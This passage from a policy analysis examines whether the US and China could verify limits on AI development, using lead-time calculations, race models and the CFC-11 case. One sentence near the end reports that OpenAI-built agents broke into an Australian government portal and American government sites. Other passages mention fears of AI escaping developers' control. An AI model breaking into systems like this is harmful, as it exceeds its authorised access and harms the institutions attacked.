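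| Rival's secret speed | 2-month lead | 7-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13 | 47 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 8 | 13 |

A rival that could cheat at full speed would erase even a seven-month lead before the nine months were up. How fast it could cheat depends largely on how much compute it could hide, and estimates of China's smuggled and domestically made chips span a wide range.

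The assumption of constant speeds is the weakest part of the calculation. AI systems already do some of the work of building their successors, so a secret project could accelerate as its own models improved. If the rival's speed rose from 0.5 to 1.5 after six months, it would catch up in just over nine months instead of 17.5. The calculation also assumes that the leader can return to full speed the moment it responds, and that it loses nothing until the rival catches up. A leader that wants to stay at least three months ahead can lose only four months of a seven-month lead, which would take ten months at the original speeds.

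A longer lead also raises *d*, the probability of detecting a violation in time, even if the monitors stay the same. Suppose the monitors have a 10 per cent chance of finding the violation each month, and a response takes three months. With a seven-month lead, they have 14.5 months to find it and about a 78 per cent chance of doing so, compared with two months and a 19 per cent chance with a two-month lead. The state with the longer lead may therefore seem more tolerant of cheating only because it has more time to detect it.

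The lead protects only the state that has it. If China kept the agreement and the United States secretly advanced at a rate of 0.5, the gap would grow over nine months from seven months to 10.6 months. The United States could therefore tolerate a delay in detection that China would find unacceptable, even if both had the same monitors and suspicions.

### What each side gives up

In the acceptance formula, a longer lead should reduce *L*, the loss from a missed violation, because a rival that cheats will still be behind for a while. It also reduces *B*, the gain from the agreement, because the leader gives up an advantage it could have kept. If a longer lead halves both *L* and *B* in the first worked example, where *B* was 10 and *C* was 2, the tolerance falls from 40 to 30 per cent. If it lowers *B* below 2, the leader won't join however good the monitoring is.

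The same problem affects even a rule that only requires states to declare their training runs. A state that is behind may welcome the warning these declarations give, but as Daley points out, a leader that expects a lasting advantage has no incentive to take part.

Whether a limit benefits a lagging state depends on the kind of limit. If both countries froze development, China would remain seven months behind for as long as the freeze lasted. If they capped AI systems at the current American level, China could catch up in seven months without cheating, and the United States would lose its lead. A lagging state should therefore welcome the cap but dislike the freeze, and it would have a stronger motive to break the freeze. A leading state that understood this would raise its estimate of *q*.

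Public Chinese commentary has stressed the danger of China being permanently in second place. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto quotes Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal for pacing an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Dodge and Hochberg, by contrast, suspect that Beijing wants a limit to hold the leader back. Both views could be right, but about different limits.

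When two states are nearly level, neither has much of a lead to give up, which should make agreement easier. But a small violation could change who is ahead. If two level states slowed to 0.1 and one secretly moved at 0.5, the cheater would be 3.6 months ahead by the time the other responded. How much that matters depends on whether the lead would be decisive. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and doubts that a race for a lasting monopoly offers a similar basis for restraint.

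### Races without an agreement

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the gap between competitors affects the care they take. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

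When every team knows the others' capabilities, the winner's safety depends on Δ, the gap between the top two teams. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is also roughly its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The two values are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so that is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. If *e* is 0.5, a gap of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, while a gap of 0.1 allows only 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

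Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with maximum enmity, whose capabilities could each be anything from 0 to 2, the paper's formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The chance is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42 per cent if both teams know both capabilities.

This model contains no agreement to cheat on, but it suggests that the temptation to cut corners is strongest in a close race, and an AI limit would have to withstand that temptation. The result about information is a weak argument against inspections, because the teams in the model can use what they learn only to decide how much risk to run. Governments with an agreement can use what they learn to confirm that the other side is holding back.

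Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) build on this work in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint without peer review, which studies two states deciding whether to pause the development of superintelligence. A state that pauses takes full precautions, while one that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure informed by surveys of researchers. The states' choices depend on the size of the lead, the advantage of winning, the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and the cost of losing control of it, which can exceed the value of winning.

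If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If neither does, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level in AI. There are two intermediate cases. In one, both would prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other will race. In the other, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues don't model monitoring, but it would help most where both states want a pause and each fears only that the other will exploit it. Where both prefer to race, detecting violations would achieve little without penalties large enough to change their minds. A paused leader fears the technology more than it fears its rival, so it prefers to pause even though it expects the laggard to race. A missed violation wouldn't change its decision, so it could tolerate almost any amount of cheating.

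In both models each side chooses once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other over time, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can race, slow down or pause whenever it likes. The risk of a disaster that ruins both grows as the more advanced firm moves further ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, they can sustain restraint, with the leader stopping at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waiting until either that research or its rival catches up.

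Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide their progress for a fixed period. A longer period lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Transparency therefore helps in this model, whereas more information usually did harm in the earlier one. The results differ mainly because these firms can respond to restraint with restraint. The hidden period resembles the nine months in the lead calculation. But the firms break no treaty when they race, so the model doesn't include inspectors or any penalty beyond the rival's decision to speed up. The leader in the model also lets its rival catch up, which few people in Washington would accept.

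### Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI

The most direct way to measure the lead is to compare release dates. If a Chinese model matches a score that an American model reached seven months earlier, the gap is seven months. ChinaTalk reports that Epoch AI has found an average gap of about seven months, and it puts the current gap at six to seven months. Public releases probably understate the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would add about two months for this.

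Amodei's estimate is similar but wider. He wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

A second method estimates the lead from compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The evidence for that figure is scarce and comes partly from DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its own R1 model.

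ChinaTalk estimates that China gains slightly more than this from following the United States. Chinese developers can also copy methods that Americans have already shown to work, and buy training data for much less a few months after American laboratories paid full price. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any of this help.

The starting gap is still six or seven months, not the larger figure of 13 or 14, because Chinese companies have already learned from the American models now available. If the United States slowed down, these companies would have fewer new models to learn from, so their own progress should slow too. Suppose half of a secret project's speed of 0.5 depended on new American work. Without that work, its speed would fall to 0.25, and a seven-month lead would last almost 47 months instead of 17.5. The real effect would be smaller at first,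 because the project could keep learning from existing models and might steal others.

By the compute method, American laboratories could also give up a lot of compute without losing their lead. A sixteenfold ratio is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time, it adds about 3.25 months. Halving American compute would then reduce the 13-month lead by a quarter. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on compute or on automated research would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

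The US lead over China in compute is much wider than its lead in models suggests. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an analysis that put Huawei's total computing capacity at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026. Yet Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in model intelligence. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, rented foreign compute and distillation (training a model on the outputs of another company's model). Anthropic sells access to its models, so it has an interest in restricting distillation, but ChinaTalk and IFP also think distillation matters a great deal.

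A state's lead in a particular AI skill can differ from its average lead. According to ChinaTalk, China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software largely on its own. AI research consists mostly of software work, so agentic coding may matter most to a secret project trying to speed up AI development. A government deciding how long it could go without detecting such a project should use the coding gap, which is probably shorter than the average gap.

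### Whether a bigger lead makes a state more tolerant

Jervis's comparison of Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars supports the claim. Britain could wait for clear evidence of aggression because it would survive being wrong. A state with a long AI lead is in a similar position while the lead lasts.

A large lead did not make the United States relaxed about verifying missile limits. It demanded inspections in 1964, when it was well ahead, and had dropped the demand by 1972, when the Soviet Union had more launchers. Missiles had become easier to monitor in the meantime, so the case doesn't show that losing the lead made Washington more tolerant.

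American leaders now speak as if their AI lead were too small to risk. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes Vice-President JD Vance as warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." A lead of six or seven months has not reassured him. Kyle Chan observes that Trump's confidence in the lead made it easier for him to approve talks. This is some evidence that a larger lead makes a state more tolerant of cheating, but talks carry little risk and don't require anyone to tolerate cheating.

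A bigger lead therefore makes a state more able to accept slow or imperfect monitoring, if it wants a limit at all. But a bigger lead may also make the state want a limit less. Among states that are ahead, those that still fear a disaster are the most likely to tolerate missed violations.

### How far ahead is far enough

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing AI enough to gain an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he thinks the American lead limits how much democracies can slow down, because if they slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead.

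If China moves at normal speed whatever the United States does, a seven-month lead lets the United States delay its own progress by exactly seven months before China draws level. The United States could stop completely for seven months or move at half speed for 14. Either way, the total delay would be seven months, well short of a year or two.

Even an agreement that China broke would let the United States slow down for longer before losing its lead. If China cheated by developing AI at half speed, the seven-month American lead would last 17.5 months, and by then American systems would be nearly 16 months behind where they would otherwise have been. A government that mainly wants time for safety research might therefore do better with a partner that cheats slowly than with no agreement.

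Some useful measures would fit within the present lead. In November Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The estimates are very uncertain, but both delays are shorter than the seven-month lead.

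Lifland, who works on AI forecasting at the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is longer than any plausible American lead, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary. ChinaTalk sees more room for the United States to regulate on its own. They disagree more about how much time safety requires than about the size of the lead.

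Amodei wants to make the limit less restrictive by keeping the lead as large as possible. His proposals, listed in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, include tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and measures against unauthorised distillation. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also favour extending the lead, to gain time and to give Washington more leverage in negotiations.

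Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that a larger lead would ever persuade Washington to slow down. On a recent visit, several people told Qian that stricter export controls would make them more comfortable with pacing, but none had a clear answer when Qian asked how large a lead would be enough. Evaluations had shown Chinese models trailing throughout the previous year, yet people kept saying that China was about to catch up.

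Qian attributes this to anxiety, which leads people to treat every Chinese strength as a sign that the lead is about to vanish. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but power can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese developers lack. Talent is another example. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian concludes that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

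Conversations on one trip can show that people had not chosen a threshold, but not that they would reject any they were offered. States also have good reason to want a margin, since nobody knows how fast a secret project could move. Still, recent American conduct fits Qian's account better than Amodei's hopes. Trump rejected a slowdown despite the American lead. Anthropic did postpone the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial", but Lifland's model suggests that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

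A wider US lead could also make China less willing to agree to AI limits. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If China responded by hiding more of its work, the United States would be less sure of its lead and might want an even larger one.

People who say the United States needs a larger lead before it can slow down could state the detection time and rival's speed they assume. If detection and response take nine months and the leader moves at a tenth of normal speed, it needs a lead of 3.6 months against a rival cheating at half speed and 8.1 months against one cheating at full speed. Most current estimates of the gap lie between those figures. Anyone who named a threshold, saw the lead pass it and then asked for a higher one without new evidence would be behaving as Qian predicts.

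## Beliefs about whether AI will decide the balance of power

How large a lead a state wants before it will tolerate cheating depends partly on how decisive it thinks AI is, meaning how much lasting power being ahead in AI would give a state over its rivals. No state has yet had AI as powerful as the boldest predictions describe, so governments have to judge its decisiveness from arguments and historical comparisons.

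### Three views of what a lead is worth

On the monopoly view, the first state to build sufficiently powerful AI could stay ahead permanently and dictate terms to the others. On the temporary-advantage view, the leader would gain a large military or economic edge, but its rivals would catch up within months or years. On the diffusion view, AI matters mainly through its use across the economy, so the country whose factories, hospitals and offices use it best gains the most, even if another country invented it.

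These views imply very different values of *L*, the loss from a missed violation. The suspicious government in the first worked example put the chance of cheating at 0.8 and its net gain from the agreement at 8. With an *L* of 100, it needed a 90 per cent chance of detection. It would need 95 per cent if it believed *L* was 200, but only 50 per cent if it believed *L* was 20. At 10, it would join with no monitoring.

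Much of the difference comes from how long the harm lasts. If a rival's secret lead does the same harm each month, a 20-month lead does twice the harm of a ten-month lead, and a monopoly does harm indefinitely. On the diffusion view, the monthly harm is also smaller, because a state can't spread a system through its whole economy and keep it secret, though it could still give the system to its spies or armed forces.

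A government can act on the monopoly view without being convinced of it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that *L* is 20 and a 10 per cent chance that the monopoly view is right and *L* is 1,000. The expected loss is then 118, and the official needs a detection probability of about 92 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if *L* were certain to be 20. This requirement can change with the evidence, unlike one based on the worst case. If the official came to think the chance of a monopoly was 1 per cent, the requirement would fall to about 66 per cent.

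### The argument for a lasting monopoly

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that AI could give one state this kind of power. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is the executive who claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 banned chips. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

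One argument starts with an AI system that can do AI research as well as the best humans, works 100 times as fast as a person, and runs as 10,000 copies at once. Even if this labour sped up progress only tenfold, developers would fit a decade of work into a year. A short lead could then become a long one. If the United States started seven months before China, it would have made as much progress as 70 months of ordinary work by the time China began.

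Hendrycks and his co-authors link better AI to power over other states by treating superintelligence as a way to speed up all military research, which makes it more than a single new weapon. Nuclear retaliation currently limits what any great power can do to another, so a state would need some way around it to gain a true monopoly of power. They also consider a lesser outcome, "subnuclear dominance", in which a state has the upper hand in everything short of nuclear war.

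People who believe this have reason to demand very strict inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues consider treaties ineffective without verification, but they put more weight on deterrence. They expect states to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for dominance, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government that holds the monopoly view could therefore spend its money on spies and saboteurs instead of inspectors. It would still need a high probability of detection, because it can't sabotage a project it hasn't found.

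People who doubt that AI will decide the balance of power usually cite the history of the atomic bomb. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that unless AI is decisive immediately, the United States may not keep a monopoly on it, just as it couldn't keep one on the bomb. Even while it was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949, the United States failed to prevent Soviet control of eastern Europe or the blockade of Berlin. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive and researcher, says in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that a very intelligent system would still need data, tools and physical experiments to discover anything new, and these take time.

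The bomb comparison is a weaker objection than it looks because bombs, unlike AI, can't help design their successors. People mostly disagree about how much faster AI research would go once AI did all of it, and how soon a shortage of chips or experimental results would slow it down. AI systems already do part of this work, and the American lead has stayed close to its recent average. So far, that fits the view that any advantage will be temporary, but it doesn't rule out a sharp change when human researchers are no longer needed.

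### The argument from diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues for the diffusion view in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. As he explained in an interview with The Wire China, a general-purpose technology such as electricity can be continually improved and has many uses, but it has its full effect only after other technologies adapt to it. Some of the first uses of electricity were in lighting, but the largest gains in productivity came much later, when factories electrified.

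Ding argues that such technologies favour the country that adopts them most widely, which may not be the country that invents them. Between 1870 and 1914 the United States overtook Britain economically, although Britain and Germany led in new industries such as chemicals. Ding attributes this to American manufacturers' use of machine tools to make interchangeable parts, a method that spread from guns to sewing machines and bicycles. In the late twentieth century, Japan dominated consumer electronics and made key semiconductor components, but its businesses adopted computers more slowly than American ones, and it never overtook the United States as the leading economy.

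Ding expects the same of AI, and thinks the United States is better placed than China. China ranked about tenth in the world on average on measures of innovation, such as research spending by leading companies, but closer to fortieth on measures of diffusion, such as links between universities and industry. By one count, 159 American universities had at least one researcher who had published at an established AI conference, compared with 29 in China. If Ding is right, a secret Chinese training run that produced the world's best model would not soon shift the economic balance, and Washington could tolerate missing it.

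In Ding's theory, a country spreads a new technology by training large numbers of ordinary engineers to install and adapt it, which takes decades. Hendrycks and his co-authors reject the comparison with electricity and argue that AI agents could replace much of this skilled labour. If so, a country with enough chips could spread AI far faster than any country spread electricity. Ding's cases also concern economic leadership, so they provide little evidence about whether a hidden AI system could disable a rival's power grid or find its submarines.

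### What Washington appears to believe

American official documents commit the government to less than American speeches suggest. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House announced a race for global dominance in AI. But it expected the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" to set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits, and it devoted a good part of the plan to getting companies and agencies to use AI. The National Security Strategy of December 2025 also aims for American technology and standards to lead the world. Neither document predicts that the first country to build superintelligence will permanently dominate the others.

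President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" comes closer to the monopoly view. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen in November he called the technology almost entirely positive and said the United States would not let anyone stifle it with "globalist" regulation, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. His administration uses "superintelligence" for all AI, so the word is not evidence of what he expects. In August 2025 his adviser David Sacks publicly dismissed the idea that one leading model would improve itself and leave the rest behind.

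Writing from outside government, Drexel (2026) reports in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that American leaders agree the AI race will shape the balance of power with China. A leader holding any of the three views could accept that. Graylin thinks belief in a decisive advantage dominates Washington's AI policy circles, and in the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* he blames it for hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He is arguing against that belief, so he may overstate how many people hold it. Sebastian Mallaby reports in The Wire China that Chris McGuire, his colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a narrower claim that China's chip shortage will hurt it more as AI needs more compute, so the American lead should widen.

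AI companies have their own reasons to call AI decisive. Anthropic argued in its essay on 2028 that AI could soon alter the balance of power among nations and that little time remained to set the terms of the competition. Its researchers know the technology well, but the company also wants tighter export controls and less distillation of its models.

### What Beijing appears to believe

Chinese official texts mostly fit the diffusion view. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI Plus policy, which set targets of more than 70 per cent use of AI-equipped devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Graylin gives the same percentages with later dates. In its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party called for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. In a July speech in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to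 Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) listed AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which he credited with leaps in economic and social development. In November he again spoke of turning innovation into economic growth, according to The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*.

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University observes that China's strategy documents don't use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across many fields. His essay in a Tsinghua University collection, Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), contrasts an American path centred on ever better models with a Chinese one that treats AI as infrastructure for the whole economy. However, the Politburo, one of the Chinese Communist Party's highest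 bodies, called for attention to general artificial intelligence in April 2023.

Military writing suggests a different view. Qi Haotian, in the same collection, writes that Xi has repeatedly urged the armed forces to adopt AI faster, and that both countries regard it as key to future military advantage. Qi expects neither to make concessions voluntarily. He also warns that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, which might tempt the weaker side to use its nuclear weapons first. A Chinese general who shared this fear would assign a high value to *L* even if officials in economic ministries saw AI as the next electricity.

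Experts and companies in China disagree as well. Di Dongsheng, in *China's AI Strategy*, likens the AI boom to the dot-com bubble and expects the powers with the most flexible institutions to thrive. Graylin thinks only one or two Chinese laboratories share the American ambition to build AGI, but Eddie Wu, who runs the technology company Alibaba, named artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal in September 2025. Ding thinks Beijing has not understood the diffusion argument and that its leaders wrongly concluded from past industrial revolutions that the country with the newest inventions wins. His book came out a year before the State Council issued AI Plus, so policy may have moved towards his view.

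Britain is a middle power whose AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 combines rapid adoption with support for British companies at the frontier, so that the country will not depend entirely on foreign ones. The plan reflects both the diffusion view and a fear of dependence. Britain too would suffer if the United States or China gained a lasting monopoly, but it has no comparable project of its own to speed up in response, so early warning of a violation would help only if an ally acted on it.

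### When one side thinks AI decisive and the other doesn't

Suppose the first of two states holds the monopoly view and the second holds the diffusion view. The first puts *L* at 200, its net gain at 8 and the chance of cheating at 0.2, so it needs an 80 per cent chance of detection. With an *L* of 100, it would need only 60 per cent. The second expects to gain 5 from an agreement, before subtracting any losses from inspections. It would lose 3 from inspections with a 60 per cent chance of detection and 6 from inspections with an 80 per cent chance. It would accept the weaker inspections but refuse the stronger ones, because the loss of 6 would exceed its gain of 5.

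If the first state thinks a state planning to cheat would be 90 per cent likely to refuse and an honest one 30 per cent likely, the refusal should raise its estimate of the chance of cheating from 20 to 43 per cent. It then needs a 91 per cent chance of detection, and the inspections required would burden the second state even more. But if the first state understood that an honest state with the diffusion view would be just as likely to refuse as one planning to cheat, it would learn nothing from the refusal and would keep asking for an 80 per cent chance of detection. The deal would still fail, but the first state would not become more suspicious.

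A state that doubts AI will decide the balance of power is reluctant to pay for inspections, but it also has less reason to cheat. In the earlier example of deterrence, a penalty of 30 and a 25 per cent chance of detection deterred a state that valued an undetected violation at 10. If the state valued the violation at only 2, a chance of about 6 per cent would be enough. A state that thinks AI will decide everything has the most to gain from cheating. An official in Beijing who takes Trump's remark literally therefore has reason to think the United States is more likely to cheat.

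American and Chinese negotiators have not yet had this argument, because Washington has proposed neither a limit nor inspections. Americans who speak as if AI will settle the contest with China mostly want to win that contest. But some of the misunderstanding is already visible in unofficial talks. In Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a participant describes Americans who worry about catastrophes and losing control of AI agents, and Chinese who talk about chip restrictions, model registration and content rules. Some of the Chinese ask why Washington doesn't regulate its own companies first if it is so worried.

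The same participant reports that Chinese experts fear joint safety tests could become a way to collect intelligence. They would probably refuse any "white-box" inspection, in which outsiders examine a model's weights, code and training data. This objection would make sense whether or not they believe AI will decide the balance of power. If anything, it would be stronger if they do, because the models would then be China's most valuable secret. Americans could therefore be wrong to read a Chinese refusal as proof of hidden work or as a lack of interest in AI's power.

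### Whether the two governments now fear the same thing

Events in 2026 made the dangers harder to dismiss. Anthropic's Mythos model was very good at finding weaknesses in software, and Geopolitechs suggests that it helped return AI safety to the official agenda between Washington and Beijing. Veja reported that agents built by OpenAI broke into an Australian government portal and several American government sites. At a conference in Wuzhen in November, the Chinese security firm Qi An Xin said that advanced models could find and exploit a weakness in hours, a task that once took months (The Standard, *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs*, 2026).

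Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that recognition of the most extreme risks is "no longer one-sided". He cites the Shanghai AI Lab, which now runs its own tests for these risks and got results that an Anthropic co-founder found similar to his company's. Mallaby formed a similar impression during eight days in China, where people he met raised AI safety without prompting, although Biden administration officials had led him to expect indifference. But his Chinese translator warned him that the conversation was confined to an elite, and that few in the Communist Party wanted to do anything except accelerate.

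Chinese and American leaders now both speak of keeping AI under human control. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called in October for joint work towards that goal, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi made the same appeal to Trump in Shenzhen. Before the meeting, Bessent spoke of keeping human judgment "firmly in command". Such statements are easy to make, and they may reflect different fears, such as AI escaping its developers' control or evading censorship. Conduct has changed less than language. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its chip controls, including the rules on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress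 on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that Bessent's speech of 10 November also left unclear whether the incident channel was working.

If both governments come to fear losing control, *B*, the gain from a working agreement, should rise for each of them. But the advances that cause the fear also make a rival's secret system more dangerous, which raises *L*. The more trusting government in the first worked example had a *B* of 10, an *L* of 100 and a tolerance of 40 per cent. If *B* doubled and nothing else changed, its tolerance would rise to 90 per cent. If *L* doubled too, its tolerance would be 45 per cent, close to the original 40, and if *L* tripled it would fall to 30 per cent. Such advances can therefore make a government keener on an agreement and more demanding about verification.

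Fear of losing control can also lower *q*, the chance of cheating, because a state that hides a dangerous system is the first to face the danger. In the last example, halving *q* would raise the tolerance from 30 to 60 per cent. Fear has this effect only if each government believes that the other is really afraid and doubts its own ability to control what it builds. A government confident in its engineers might agree that the technology is dangerous and cheat anyway.

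States can more easily share a fear of criminals and terrorists, because it doesn't require them to agree about superintelligence or the balance of power. Mallaby wants both governments to review powerful models before release and to stop developers publishing the weights of dangerous ones. China would give up more, because its companies publish far more of their models. However, the head of one Chinese company told him he wasn't sure how much longer they could do so. A ban on publishing dangerous weights would need few inspectors, because anyone can see when a company publishes a model. Nobody could recall the weights once others had copied them, so the ban would have to deter companies by making it certain that violations would be exposed. It would not cover either side's secret projects.

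## Government control over AI companies

Cold War governments mostly promised to limit weapons they owned. An AI limit would mainly restrict private companies, which train most of the leading models on chips they own or rent. A government that signs one is therefore promising how other people will behave. A rival has to judge whether that government can make its companies comply, whether it would know if one didn't, and whether it could prove this to outsiders. A government may have a strict law but no inspectors, or may have good inspectors but keep their findings secret.

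### Why strong control cuts both ways

A government with great power over its AI companies can order them to obey a limit, but it can also order one of them to break the limit, supply that company with chips and forbid its staff to talk. A government with less power would find it harder both to enforce the limit and to cheat on it.

Let *g* be the chance that a rival's government arranges a violation, and *c* the chance that a company commits one against the government's wishes. If the two are independent, the overall chance of cheating is

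*q* = 1 − (1 − *g*)(1 − *c*)

Suppose *g* is 0.15 and *c* is 0.05 in a state with strong control, while *g* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.15 in a state with weak control. Then *q* is about 0.19 for both. With the earlier figures of 8 for the net gain and 100 for the loss from a missed violation, another government's tolerance would be about 42 per cent for either state.

But the remedies differ. If the weaker government passed a law that cut *c* to 0.05, *q* would fall to just under 0.10 and the other side's tolerance would rise to 82 per cent. If the stronger government eliminated company violations, *q* would still be 0.15 and the other side's tolerance would be only 53 per cent, because most of the suspicion concerns the government itself.

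A state-backed violation may also be harder to detect, because the company has its government's help. If it were acting alone, it would have to hide the violation from that government, which can demand its records and question its staff.

### A banned gas from eastern China

Factories once used CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, countries agreed to stop producing it by 2010, and by then they were reporting almost no production. Old foam still leaks the gas, but scientists expected the amount in the atmosphere to fall faster as less gas remained in the foam.

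*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell about half as fast after 2012 as before. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which pointed to new emissions in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, the gas had also begun to arrive together with other industrial pollutants from eastern Asia.

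A simple model of the atmosphere put the increase in emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. Changes in atmospheric circulation could explain part of the slowdown, so the true increase might have been as little as half that. Montzka and colleagues thought old foam was an improbable source, because it would have had to release its gas about twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. They concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 and not reporting it.

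Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the gas to eastern China using measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They used weather data to simulate how pollution travels and compared the results with the concentrations at the two stations, as Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Nobody could locate the source of the rest, partly because the monitoring network had gaps.

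Meanwhile, journalists and environmental campaigners had reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using the gas. According to The Conversation (2019), the Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants over several years. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year from their 2014–2017 level and had returned to roughly their pre-2013 level. Global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019.

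Public exposure may not fully explain why CFC-11 emissions fell. Emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 fell a year or two earlier. This suggests that production was declining during 2017 and 2018, but the first paper did not appear until May 2018.

Nobody can tell from the emissions who authorised the factories. Officials in Beijing may not have known about the production, local officials may have protected the factories, or people higher up may have ignored them. The later fall in emissions fits all three accounts, because even a government that had tolerated the cheating would have had reason to stop it once foreigners noticed. The case is better evidence about the state's control over businesses. Despite its sweeping powers over them, the state failed for years to enforce a ban on a gas it had no obvious strategic reason to want, whereas it might well want a forbidden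 AI system.

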